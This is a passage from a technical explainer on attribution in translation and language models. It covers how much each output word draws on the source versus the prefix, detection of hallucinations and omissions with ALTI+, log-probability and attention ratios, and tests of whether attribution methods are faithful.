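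The study also measured the entropy of the source scores, which is low when one source word gets nearly all the relevance and high when many words share it. Entropy rose over about the first two thirds of the translation, then fell, except at the final punctuation mark and the end marker, where it was very high. So when the model ended a sentence, the source had little influence, and that influence was spread over many words. This would make sense if stopping depends on whether any part of the source is still untranslated.

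### More data and longer training

Models trained on more data had a higher source share and lower entropy, whether the prefixes came from human translations or from the models themselves. This is plausibly because more examples teach a model more about which French words can translate which English words. With few examples, common French word sequences may be easier to learn than these translations.

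Within a single training run, however, the source share didn't simply rise.

| Stage of training | Source share | Entropy of source scores | Entropy of prefix scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Second | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Third | Falls slightly | Rises slightly | Falls slightly |

Most of the change happened in the first stage. After about 20,000 training batches, the scores were already close to those of the finished model. With 20 million sentence pairs, Voita and colleagues also saw a slow fourth stage in which both kinds of entropy fell again.

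The source share may fall at first because the model learns which French words tend to follow one another before it learns how they depend on the English, but the scores alone can't confirm this. Because the share changes during training, it is hard to compare between two models if one has had much less training.

### Changing the prefix

Voita and colleagues then gave the model three kinds of prefix: the human reference translation, the model's own translation, and an unrelated French sentence from the same test set.

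The source share was higher on the model's own prefixes than on reference prefixes, and the source scores were more concentrated. The researchers suggest that a model's translations are easier to continue because they have fewer rare words, simpler syntax and less reordering.

With unrelated prefixes, the source share fell sharply at every position, even when the prefix was a single token. The entropy of the source scores was high and roughly constant. Voita and colleagues describe this as a hallucination mode, in which the model continues the French text and makes little use of the English.

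These experiments always explained the word the model ranked highest, not the next word of the supplied text. If the reference continues with *canapé* ("sofa") but the model ranks *fauteuil* ("armchair") highest, the scores explain *fauteuil*. The lower source share on reference prefixes therefore doesn't show that the translator's words depended less on the source. After an unrelated prefix, the top word is probably one that continues the unrelated sentence, so it isn't surprising that most of the attribution goes to the prefix. The score of the correct French word might depend much more on the source.

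The experiment also gave the model no chance to recover, because each step added another word of the unrelated sentence to the prefix, whatever the model would have chosen. To find out whether one wrong word starts a hallucination, a researcher has to supply that word and let the model write the rest.

### Exposure bias

In standard training, the model predicts each word of a reference translation from a correct prefix. In use, it continues its own output, which may contain mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich had linked it to hallucination and suggested that it makes a model rely too much on the prefix, but they hadn't measured that reliance.

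Voita and colleagues measured it by comparing the standard model with models trained in other ways. One method, minimum risk training, has the model score several candidate translations $\tilde{y}$ of a source $x$ and minimises the expected error:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how far a candidate is from the reference $y$. Suppose two candidates have errors of 0.7 and 0.2, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The risk is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7 lowers it to 0.35. The model therefore learns from whole candidate translations, not only from correct prefixes.

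The other method, word dropout, replaces 10% of tokens with random ones during training. On the target side, this exposes the model to imperfect prefixes. The researchers also tried it on the source side for comparison.

| Change to training | Source share on the model's own prefixes | Source share on unrelated prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | Rises | Rises to the highest of all the models |
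| Word dropout on the target | Rises | Rises |
| Word dropout on the source | Hardly changes | Falls |

Voita and colleagues conclude that exposure bias makes models rely more on the prefix. They also mention a simpler explanation for the dropout results, which is that a model relies less on whichever side contained random words during training. The results from minimum risk training are better evidence for exposure bias because this method doesn't insert random words. It also made the source scores more concentrated, whereas both kinds of dropout spread them out on the model's own prefixes.

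None of these measurements counts hallucinations. The connection depends on Wang and Sennrich's separate finding that minimum risk training reduces them.

### One corrupted token

Ferrando and colleagues inserted a special token for unknown words into the prefix of their German-English model, let the model continue, and compared the resulting translations with the originals. They counted a new translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score was at most 3 and the original's was at least 20. ALTI+, which estimates each input's contribution to the decoder's final state, gave the source a much lower share in these hallucinations.

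Hallucinations induced by an inserted token are closer to real ones than output produced by supplying an unrelated prefix at every step, but the token may lower the source share by itself. Comparing these hallucinations with translations that stayed correct despite the inserted token would separate the token's effect from that of hallucination.

#### Low-resource languages

The same researchers applied ALTI+ to M2M-100, the multilingual model from the Dutch example. They defined high-resource languages as those with over 100 million translated sentence pairs, and low-resource languages as those with under 1 million. The source share was much lower when the model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, two low-resource languages, than in the reverse direction.

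Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a Zulu or Xhosa prefix may affect the model much like a corrupted one, because the model was trained on so little text in these languages. They say this needs further research. Word structure could also contribute. Zulu and Xhosa build long words out of many parts, and a tokeniser may split such words into many pieces. The later pieces often depend heavily on the earlier ones, so the source share could be low even in a good translation.

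### Detecting hallucinations with the source share

If hallucinations have a low source share, a low share might identify them. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, using hallucinations that a model produced from uncorrupted input. They calculated each output token's source share with ALTI+ and averaged the shares over the translation.

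The test data came from Guerreiro and colleagues, who had used ten detection methods to pick 3,415 suspicious cases from 1.8 million German-to-English translations. Professional annotators judged 323 of them to be hallucinations and 1,044 to have less serious errors. Some hallucinations were fully detached, meaning the source supported none of their content. Others were partly detached or repeated the same words over and over.

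Dale and colleagues compared the source share with the average log-probability of the output and with three external models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality, LaBSE compares the meanings of the source and the translation, and XNLI predicts whether each text follows from the other. AUROC is the probability, as a percentage, that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random other translation, so 50 is chance. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector catches 90% of all hallucinations.

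| Detector | All hallucinations: AUROC | Precision | Fully detached: AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source share | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 60.4 |

The source share detected fully detached hallucinations with more than twice the precision of log-probability and roughly matched the best external models. It was not very useful for detecting hallucinations in general. To catch 90% of them, a user would have to flag about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, and only 12.5% of those flagged would be hallucinations. That is only slightly better than flagging translations at random, which would give 9.5%.

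Averaging over the whole output probably explains much of this difference, as Dale and colleagues suggest. Suppose a normal token has a source share of 0.6 and a hallucinated one has 0.3. In a 20-token output, the average is 0.3 if every token is hallucinated but 0.54 if only four are, and 0.54 may be within the normal range.

Ordinary translation errors had about the same source shares as correct translations. The source share can therefore help detect when a model translated without relying on the source, but not when it misunderstood the source.

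An unusually long translation also tends to get a lower source share. If all tokens had equal scores, the average source share would be about 69% when the translation is as long as the source, but 55% when it is twice as long. Comparing ALTI+ with a detector that uses only the source and translation lengths would show how much this length effect matters.

Precision would also be much lower in ordinary use, because hallucinations are rare. If one translation in 1,000 is a hallucination, and a detector catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 1% of other translations, only about 8% of the translations it flags would be hallucinations.

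#### Choosing a better translation

Dale and colleagues also used the source share to replace suspicious translations. For each one, they had the model generate ten alternatives with some of its internal values randomly switched off, and kept the one with the highest source share. On 200 sentences, most of which had produced hallucinations, this raised the percentage of correct translations from 20% to 49%. Choosing with COMET-QE instead gave 54%, and with LaBSE 56%.

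All three methods cut the hallucination rate by a factor of 2.5 to 3, with no significant difference between the source share and COMET-QE. But the human evaluation didn't include a randomly chosen alternative, so some of the improvement may have come just from generating another translation.

Choosing translations by source share didn't improve sentences that the model had already translated correctly. Their average score on COMET, a quality measure that uses a reference translation, fell slightly from 0.27 to 0.25. Choosing by LaBSE raised it to 0.39.

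### Does the result hold for other languages?

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) only partly reproduced the German-English results in a larger test. Its dataset covers 18 translation directions, including English to and from Arabic, Chinese, Kashmiri and Yoruba. It has 2,865 examples according to *OTTAWA* (2024), which used it to test detectors. The translations came from a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a multilingual encoder-decoder, and professional translators marked the hallucinated and omitted words.

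Log-probability was the most reliable internal detector of hallucinated sentences across the 18 translation directions, and the source share no longer outperformed it. Dale and colleagues say the result changed because earlier studies drew their conclusions from a single language pair.

How researchers selected the examples may also have contributed. The ten methods used to select examples for the German-English dataset included measures of the model's uncertainty but not the source share. Correct translations that scored high on uncertainty were therefore more likely to enter the dataset, which could have put log-probability at a disadvantage. For HalOmi, researchers selected examples using both log-probability and the source share.

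Detectors did better on high-resource languages (best score 0.89) than on low-resource ones (0.79). The score is similar to AUROC but also measures whether a detector ranks severe hallucinations above milder ones. XNLI dropped to nearly chance on low-resource languages, presumably because it was trained on too little text in them. The exception among external models was BLASER-QE, which estimates translation quality from multilingual sentence vectors. It matched the best detectors on high-resource languages and beat them on low-resource ones.

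A detector for abnormal attention patterns did little better than chance on hallucinations, though it had performed well on the German-English data. NLLB gives much of its attention to the end-of-sentence marker, but excluding that marker didn't significantly improve detection. These results fit the earlier reasons for not treating attention weights as a source share.

Dale and colleagues also compared natural hallucinations with ones made by perturbing the model, and found that conclusions about detectors often didn't hold for both. This is a reason to be cautious about results from corrupted prefixes. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, however, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) induced hallucinations by changing the source, studied how the token contributions differed, and built a detector from those differences. They report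 that it beat quality-estimation models on natural hallucinations in English-Chinese and German-English. Artificial examples can apparently help researchers find a signal, but the signal then needs testing on natural ones.

#### Finding omissions

Measuring how much the model used each source word is more useful for detecting omissions than measuring how much each output word relied on the source. Dale and colleagues added up each source token's ALTI+ scores across the translation, then averaged these totals across the source tokens. A low average suggests that the translation left something out.

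This was the best detector of omissions in their tests. In one example, an English passage said that the discovery of a tomb in 1922 had made its occupant a celebrity, and then that the tomb was virtually undisturbed. The Spanish translation left out the second part. The ordinary source share was 0.56, but average source use was 0.29. The first part could support every Spanish word well even though the model had not used the second.

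### Hallucinations in decoder-only translation models

In a decoder-only model, a low source share may mean that the model used something else in the prompt, such as an example translation. Zaranis and colleagues tested whether a low share still predicts hallucinations, using the models and five-example prompts described earlier. They used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger language model, to identify the fully detached hallucinations.

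| Model | Direction | Hallucinations | AUROC of a low source share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | German to English | 11 | 97.3 |
| Tower | English to Russian | 10 | 88.7 |
| Llama-2 | English to Russian | 23 | 52.3 |

Tower's hallucinations were usually exact copies of a translation in the prompt. In one case, Tower copied the translation from the first example, and the source contributed only about a quarter as much as that example's source side. As the output grew, the first example's contribution rose steeply and the source's fell. Llama-2's hallucinations were usually not copies, and using a low source share to detect them worked no better than chance.

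Copying is a narrow kind of hallucination, and comparing the output with the example translations would catch exact copies without attribution. The contributions are more useful for showing which part of the prompt the model relied on.

The samples are also very small. If one of the 11 German-English hallucinations moved from the most suspicious position to the middle of the ranking, the AUROC would fall by about 4.5 points. Most of the other 13 combinations of model and direction produced between zero and five hallucinations, too few for a useful test.

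A low source share early in the output can also be harmless. Zaranis and colleagues found correct translations that began with a low share because some of the examples had a similar meaning. The source's share then rose as the translation continued. An alarm based on the first few words would have wrongly flagged these translations.

### Comparing attention to the context and the response

Hallucination is also a problem in summaries and answers based on documents. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tried to detect it with attention weights. For each attention head, they compared the average weight on a context token with the average weight on a token that the model had already generated:

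$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

The lookback ratio compares average attention per token, so it differs from the source's share of total attention. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to 1,000 context tokens and 0.2 to 50 generated tokens. The average weight is 0.0008 for a context token and 0.004 for a generated token, so the lookback ratio is only 0.17, even though the context gets 80% of the attention. Averaging prevents a long document from getting a high ratio just because of its length.

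*LEMON* (2026), which also uses attention maps to monitor language models, describes a version of the ratio that compares attention to the whole prompt with attention to the response. The prompt's average then includes the first token, which may be an attention sink, so a head that puts most of its attention there can have a high ratio without drawing on the document.

Lookback Lens averages the ratios from each of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 heads over a stretch of text and gives them to a simple classifier. The classifier learns a weight for each head, so the method doesn't assume that a high ratio is good. The training data were 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions. GPT-4o labelled the hallucinated parts, and its labels agreed with human judgments in 97% of 70 sampled summaries.

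The researchers trained Lookback Lens and a classifier based on the model's hidden states on one task and tested them on the other. They also tested an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. It was already trained, so only the second task in each column heading below applies to it. The table gives AUROC for passages with known boundaries and for windows of eight tokens, which are more realistic because a user doesn't know where a hallucination starts.

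| Detector | Known passages: answers to summaries | Summaries to answers | Windows: answers to summaries | Summaries to answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states from layer 28 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Existing entailment model | 76.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |

On a new task, Lookback Lens was about as good as the hidden-state classifier on known passages and better on windows, though its window score of 66 is still weak. When training and test data came from the same task, the hidden-state classifier was clearly better on windows, scoring above 95 compared with 85 to 87 for Lookback Lens. The attention ratios seem to lose some task-specific information but carry over better to a new task.

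#### Some heads point the other way

More attention to the context indicated a truthful passage for some heads, while more attention to the generated text did so for others. In the test on summaries, the 100 heads with the strongest positive weights gave an AUROC of 75.4, and the 100 with the strongest negative weights gave 74.4. The 100 most influential heads, regardless of sign, gave 82.8.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that some heads keep the response grounded in the context and others keep it consistent with itself. They didn't test this, but their results are a problem for any detector that treats attention to earlier output as a sign of hallucination. Averaging all the heads together could cancel out much of the useful information.

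#### Using the detector during generation

The detector can't rank candidates for the next token, because attention at that step is the same for all of them. Chuang and colleagues therefore had the model generate eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one the detector scored as most truthful, and repeated the process.

Lookback Lens raised the percentage of correct summaries on XSum, a set of news articles, from 49.0% to 58.6%. The existing entailment model reached 59.0%, but it was trained on about 731,000 labelled examples, compared with about 1,000 for Lookback Lens. Classifiers based on hidden states gave no improvement with the same procedure, so generating more options can't explain the gain by itself.

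Moving the detector to another model was harder. Chuang and colleagues fitted a mapping from the heads of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 to those of the smaller model. On known passages in summaries, the transferred detector had an AUROC of 73.5, compared with 84.0 for one trained directly on the larger model.

#### Which detector works best?

These results don't give a single ranking. HalOmi tests whole translations from an encoder-decoder, the figures from Zaranis and colleagues depend on a few dozen hallucinations from decoder-only models, and Lookback Lens tests parts of summaries and answers. An AUROC of 85 on one task isn't necessarily better than 80 on a harder one.

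None of these studies compares source share, log-probability, lookback ratios and an external checker on the same outputs of a recent model, which would be useful. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. For translation, the evidence favours LaBSE or BLASER-QE if an external model is available for the language. If not, log-probability is the safer choice for whole sentences, with source share as an extra check for output that is fully detached from the source.

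### Correct words with a low share, and errors with a high one

Many correct words depend mainly on the prefix. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, M2M-100 relied on "thanks" to predict "for", on "introducing" to predict "into", and on "Mr." to predict "Williams". The end of an idiom such as "think outside the box" also depends mainly on the prefix. A detector that flagged every word with a low source share would mark many of these correct words as hallucinations.

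Errors can also have a high source share, as in these English-Spanish examples that Dale and colleagues picked out from HalOmi:

| English source | Spanish output | Source share | Annotators' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia | A full translation | 0.64 | Correct |
| ":::Jeez." | *Dios mío.* | 0.58 | Correct |
| "Former U.S. Speaker of the House Newt Gingrich…" | Adds *de Representantes* ("of Representatives") | 0.64 | Partial hallucination |
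| "Bye," | *Hasta luego, amigo.* ("See you later, friend.") | 0.58 | Hallucination |
| ":Oh" | *¿Por qué no lo haces?* ("Why don't you do it?") | 0.37 | Hallucination |
| A date and time | A sentence about a social security bill | 0.23 | Hallucination |

The last two outputs have little to do with their sources, and their shares are low. But no threshold can separate *Dios mío* from *Hasta luego, amigo*, since both have a share of 0.58. The addition to the Gingrich sentence is a very mild hallucination, because "the House" refers to the House of Representatives. The source supplied nearly everything else in that sentence, and probably prompted the addition too.

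The Dutch mistranslation *zijn* is a similar case, since the word it mistranslates, "her", had the highest source score.

Scoring each word separately avoids averaging a few bad words with many good ones. On HalOmi, ALTI+ contributions detected hallucinated words better than log-probability did, although log-probability was better for whole sentences. But the ALTI+ detector tended to flag words at the ends of sentences, where the source share is usually low anyway. Comparing each word's source share with the average for its position might reduce these false alarms.

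Log-probability concentrated on the beginnings of sentences instead. Dale and colleagues found that log-probability and ALTI+ scores together detected both hallucinated and omitted words noticeably better than either did alone.

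## When is a measured split misleading, and how can it be checked?

Forced decoding produces a split for any supplied text, including text the model would almost never write. The split describes how the model processes that text, which can differ from how it processes text it generates itself. Voita and colleagues, for example, measured a higher source share on prefixes generated by the model than on prefixes written by people.

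### Errors that appear only in supplied text

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, tested whether a model's preference between two supplied sentences predicts what it writes. They used two almost certainly false claims about English-German translation models. One was that the models overuse *Ding* ("thing") in place of other nouns. The other was that they use the genitive case after prepositions that need the dative, a mistake people make when they try too hard to sound correct. Both errors are very rare in the models' actual translations.

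For each reference translation, the researchers made a second version that contained the error. They forced both versions through the model and compared the average log-probability per token. They counted an error whenever the wrong version scored higher. A reliable test should have counted almost none. They also tested two errors that translation models do make, leaving out the negative prefix *un-* and leaving out a whole clause.

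The models were large transformers trained on 42.9 million sentence pairs, and smaller distilled models trained on the large models' translations. The reference translations came from people or from commercial translation systems. The table shows how often each model scored the wrong version higher.

| Error | Large, human text | Large, machine text | Distilled, human text | Distilled, machine text |
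|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ding* | 0.9% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Wrong genitive | 4.6% | 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Missing *un-* | 6.0% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 6.1% |
| Missing clause | 24.5% | 12.3% | 28.7% | 13.7% |

The distilled models seemed to get the genitive wrong in almost one in eleven cases on human-written text. This error nearly disappeared on machine-generated text, and the test still detected missing clauses there.

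In one example, the source sentence was "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." A distilled model translated "committee" as *Ausschuss* and "appointment" as *Ernennung*, and its translation had an average log-probability of −0.09, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 91%. The human translation used *Gremium* and *Personalie* and scored −3.61, or about 3%. Replacing *Personalie* with *Ding* raised the score to −2.34, so the test counted an error. With the machine-written sentence, the correct version scored higher than the incorrect one, at −0.09 compared with −1.25.

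Some of the improvement on machine text could come from losing difficult examples. Vamvas and Sennrich dropped machine translations they couldn't check automatically, which cut the genitive set from 3,404 pairs to 635. But the *Ding* set stayed almost the same size, and its false errors also fell.

The researchers didn't compute attribution scores, but they studied the kind of preference that contrastive attribution explains. An analyst could attribute the model's preference for *Ding* over *Personalie* and get a precise split between source and prefix, even though that choice would never arise in the model's own translation. Human text is still the right choice for studying a tool that continues a translator's sentence, because the tool will often receive unlikely prefixes.

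### Signs of a mismatch

The simplest precaution is to report each forced token's probability and rank. A token with a probability of 0.05 can rank anywhere from first to twentieth, depending on how the model distributes the remaining probability. It can't rank lower, because the probabilities would then add up to more than one. *Leerkracht* had about this probability in the Dutch example, so its rank would help show how unusual the choice was.

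Vamvas and Sennrich measure how far a whole text is from the model's natural output by taking the average log-probability of the model's own translation and subtracting that of the supplied version with the highest score. On the *Ding* set, the gap for human text was 1.2 in the large models and 2.5 in the distilled ones, so a typical supplied token was about 3 and 12 times less likely, respectively, than a token of the model's own. For machine text, the gaps were only 0.3 and 0.7. They recommend using this measure to compare texts for one model, not to compare models. An average can hide a single very unlikely word, so it doesn't replace the list of token probabilities.

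If the gap is large, the analyst can start from the model's own translation and change only the word being studied. For the Dutch sentence, this means keeping *De leraar verliest* and comparing *zijn* with *haar*. If the study needs a human reference, the analyst can also run the same analysis on the model's output to check whether the finding depends on the reference.

An analyst can also check the tokenisation and the prompt template by forcing the model's own output back through the model. If the model originally chose the most likely token at each step, every token should rank first again, with nearly the same probability as before. A lower rank suggests a missing marker, an extra space or a different template. Beam search, which keeps several candidate translations, can select tokens that don't rank first, but their probabilities should still match the original ones.

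### When methods disagree

Even with natural text, two methods can give different splits. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, compared attention weights with a direct test of each side. They added random noise to the source embeddings many times while keeping the prefix intact, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied:

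$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(P_n - \bar{P}\big)^2$$

Here $P_n$ is the word's probability with the $n$th noisy copy of the source, and $\bar{P}$ is the average over all $N$ copies. They then did the same for the prefix, with the source intact. The noise in each dimension had a standard deviation of 1% of the token vector's length.

The test gave sensible results on a German-English example. The prefix had a large effect on "gentlemen" in "ladies and gentlemen", while "bur", the first piece of "Burtone" in "thanking Mr Burtone for his report", depended almost entirely on the source.

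The attention weights aligned words poorly. In the layer that aligned best, 60.6% of the errors were words matched with the end-of-sentence marker or the final punctuation mark, which the model uses to skip the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore argue that these errors are informative. 49.1% of prepositions put more than half of their attention on the final tokens, compared with 6.8% of numerals. This makes sense because an earlier target word often determines the preposition, whereas a number usually has to come from the source.

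They conclude that attention weights largely explain the model's predictions. The breakdown by word type supports this, but they plot the contributions of the two sides for only one sentence and give no correlation over the test set. The explanation also requires knowing which token the model uses to skip the source. In one of five training runs, that token was the final punctuation mark instead of the end marker, so an analyst who excluded only the end marker would have missed it.

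The noise test is also not fully independent of gradient methods. If the noise is small and $\lambda$ is its relative size, the variance is approximately:

$$C_S(y_t) \approx \lambda^2 \sum_j \lVert x_j \rVert^2 \, \lVert \nabla_{x_j} P \rVert^2$$

This is a sum of squared gradient lengths, weighted by the squared lengths of the embeddings. The noise test and a gradient method therefore agree partly by construction. Both can also understate a word's importance when another word is enough to determine the prediction.

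When methods disagree, it helps to check first that they explain the same score and use the same boundary between source and prefix. Two methods may still give different values for the source share but agree that it falls towards the end of a sentence. The fall is then a safer finding than either value. If they also disagree about the direction, the analyst has to change the inputs and measure the effect.

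### Human alignments can't validate a split

Agreement with human word alignments can't show which method splits attribution correctly between source and prefix, because annotators mark only which source word corresponds to each target word. Suppose three source words score 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the prefix gets the remaining 0.4. Dividing the source scores by ten and giving the rest to the prefix lowers the source share from 0.60 to 0.06. The first source word still has the highest source score, so the alignment stays the same.

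Human alignments also describe the reference translation. If the model's preferred word is different, they don't show which source word it should depend on.

Asking annotators to mark important words in both the source and the prefix would solve only part of the problem, because people may choose words the model didn't use. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, detected no correlation between overlap with human choices and the results of tests that changed the input. They used about 400 examples for each of three models, enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 or more in most cases, but not a much weaker one.

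### A small deletion test

A better check is to delete the tokens that a method ranks highest and compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of random tokens. In the invented example below, a model gives the next word a probability of 0.80 and a method reports a source share of 0.70. The analyst deletes the two highest-ranked source tokens, restores them, and then deletes the two highest-ranked prefix tokens. The analyst also repeats both tests, replacing the tokens with words that fit the sentence instead of deleting them. The random rows give the median over many draws.

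| Tokens changed | Probability after deletion | Drop in log-probability | Probability after replacement | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two source tokens | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| Two random source tokens | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Top two prefix tokens | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Two random prefix tokens | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

On the source side, the highest-ranked tokens clearly matter more than random ones. The ranking of prefix tokens is also useful, but deletion makes it look no better than chance because it damages the text. A prefix with two missing words may be ungrammatical whichever words are missing, and the model may be reacting to that. When tokens are replaced instead, random changes hardly matter, while changing the highest-ranked tokens still lowers the probability.

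The replacement test also gives drops of 1.16 and 0.43, and the first is 73% of their sum. This is close to the reported 0.70, but replacing three tokens on each side instead of two could change the percentage. The test therefore supports the ranking within each side more than the exact split.

### Deletion and replacement can give opposite results

Basu and Chakraborty ran a similar comparison on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of input tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They measured how often this preserved the model's prediction better than keeping a random set of the same size. They call this the win rate, and 50% is chance.

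The results often depended on whether text was deleted or replaced. For attention weights in Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Because the difference changed direction between tasks, no fixed correction would work for both. Replacement didn't produce natural text either. For example, a shortened review could become "gorgeous a seductive an".

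With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty describe these as worse than random, though six of them were above 47%, which is close to chance. Most of the 18 used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

Their results also show why the random comparison matters. In 120 tests on the written reasoning of larger models, they compared the win rate with a common measure that has no random baseline. The two measures led to different verdicts in 53 tests, and in 49 of these only the one without a baseline was favourable. Removing almost anything made the output worse, so a large drop alone was weak evidence for the explanation.

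Prompt wording can also change the result. On the sentence-pair task, the win rate for gradients in GPT-2 ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts. GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time with each prompt, so it may not have been using the sentences in any stable way. It makes sense to check that a model can do a task before testing an explanation of how it does it.

More natural replacements may help. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) presents a test in which a text generator alters the input but keeps it looking like normal text. The results were consistent across generators, but not across other ways of replacing tokens. The paper also reports that natural inputs are especially important for models not fine-tuned on the test data.

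### Tests on generated text

Basu and Chakraborty's token-level tests cover only tasks where the model chooses a label. Researchers usually test attribution for generated text by changing the prompt and scoring the original response, as Walker and Ewetz do. Shilpika and colleagues use four measures to compare their method with five others on a fixed response.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a problem with two existing measures of this kind, which keep each input token with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method that gives higher scores therefore keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words, while most established methods kept around 20. Random scores then beat every method except Huang and Chan's own on the measure of whether the kept words were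 sufficient.

They solve this by raising all of a method's scores to one power, chosen so that every method keeps the same fraction of the text on average. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.81 average 0.53. Their square roots, 0.5 and 0.9, average 0.70 and stay in the same order.

Huang and Chan tested eight methods on Llama 8B and Mistral 7B models. Most methods beat random scores at identifying sufficient words only when the test kept more than half of the text. The researchers can't tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

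When the test removed the important words from biography-writing prompts, one of the eight methods scored below random on one model, and five did on the other. A method that passes the test on one model may therefore fail it on another. The researchers who designed this measure also designed the method with the best average on it for both models, so that result deserves some caution.

They also ran the tests with the attention weights held at their original values. This shows what the changed tokens contributed under the original attention pattern, whereas recomputing the weights lets the model attend to other words. Holding the weights fixed matches the assumptions of ALTI+ more closely, but it doesn't show how the model would normally respond to the changed text.

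Both measures apply to the input text, so they don't test target-side scores unless the analyst extends them to the prefix.

An analyst can also let the model write a new response after the deletion. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests whether the new text still supports the original sentence. Deletion had a limited effect on this support, because a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. If the analyst removes a person's birthplace from the source and the new biography still gives it correctly, the model may have learned it in training. Testing with invented people and facts would reduce this problem.

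### Swapping the source

Replacing the whole source with an unrelated one avoids gaps in the text. The analyst keeps the prefix fixed and measures how much the probability of the same next word falls:

$$D_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y_t \mid x^{(k)}, y_{<t})$$

Here $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(K)}$ are other source texts of similar length. In the German-English example, $D_t$ should be large for "bur" and small for "gentlemen". The analyst can calculate $D_t$ for many words and check whether those with a higher source share also have larger drops. Comparing words at similar positions prevents the growing prefix from creating this correlation.

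Replacing the source with an unrelated sentence tests the split more directly than deleting a few tokens, because it changes one whole side. But the new source also supports other words. If it is about fishing, the model may start to translate it, which lowers the probability of the original word further. The drop therefore measures the effect of the original source compared with having another source, not compared with having none. The drop can also be small for a word with a high source share if both the source and the prefix support that word.

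### Copying tasks with a known answer

A copying task can be used to check a measured split because the analyst knows where the answer came from. In a source-side test, the model could copy a list of random codes from the source. The earlier codes give no clue about the next one, so the source token for the next code should get a high score. In a prefix-side test, the source doesn't contain the codes, and the analyst can supply an output that already lists them once for the model to repeat. A useful method should give the source a clearly higher share in the first test than in the second.

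Even here, the correct share isn't exactly 100% or 0%. To copy the fourth code from the source, the model must use the prefix to tell that it has already written three. The instruction to copy also affects the output. The tests can therefore show that a method gets the order wrong, but they can't confirm an exact percentage. They also apply only when the model copies correctly, and lists of random codes aren't much like ordinary translation.

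### Can a student model use the explanation?

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, published in March 2026, tests whether an attribution map from one translation model (the teacher) helps another model (the student) reproduce the teacher's translations. It should help if it describes how the teacher connects source and target words.

In the main test of faithfulness, the researchers used a Marian-MT model to translate German, French and Arabic sentences into English. They extracted source-side maps for these translations using eight methods in Inseq. They then trained student models of the same type with the maps added to the encoder's self-attention, using up to 220,000 sentence pairs per language. At test time, each student received a new source sentence and its map, and had to predict the Marian-MT model's translation.

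The table shows the overlap between the student's and the teacher's translations in BLEU, where 100 is an exact match. For these results, the researchers multiplied the encoder's attention scores by the map before the softmax, which generally worked better than adding, averaging or replacing.

| Map given to the student | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| Attention weights | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
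| Value zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain gradients | 66.6 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| Gradient × input | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 66.3 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| GradientSHAP | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |

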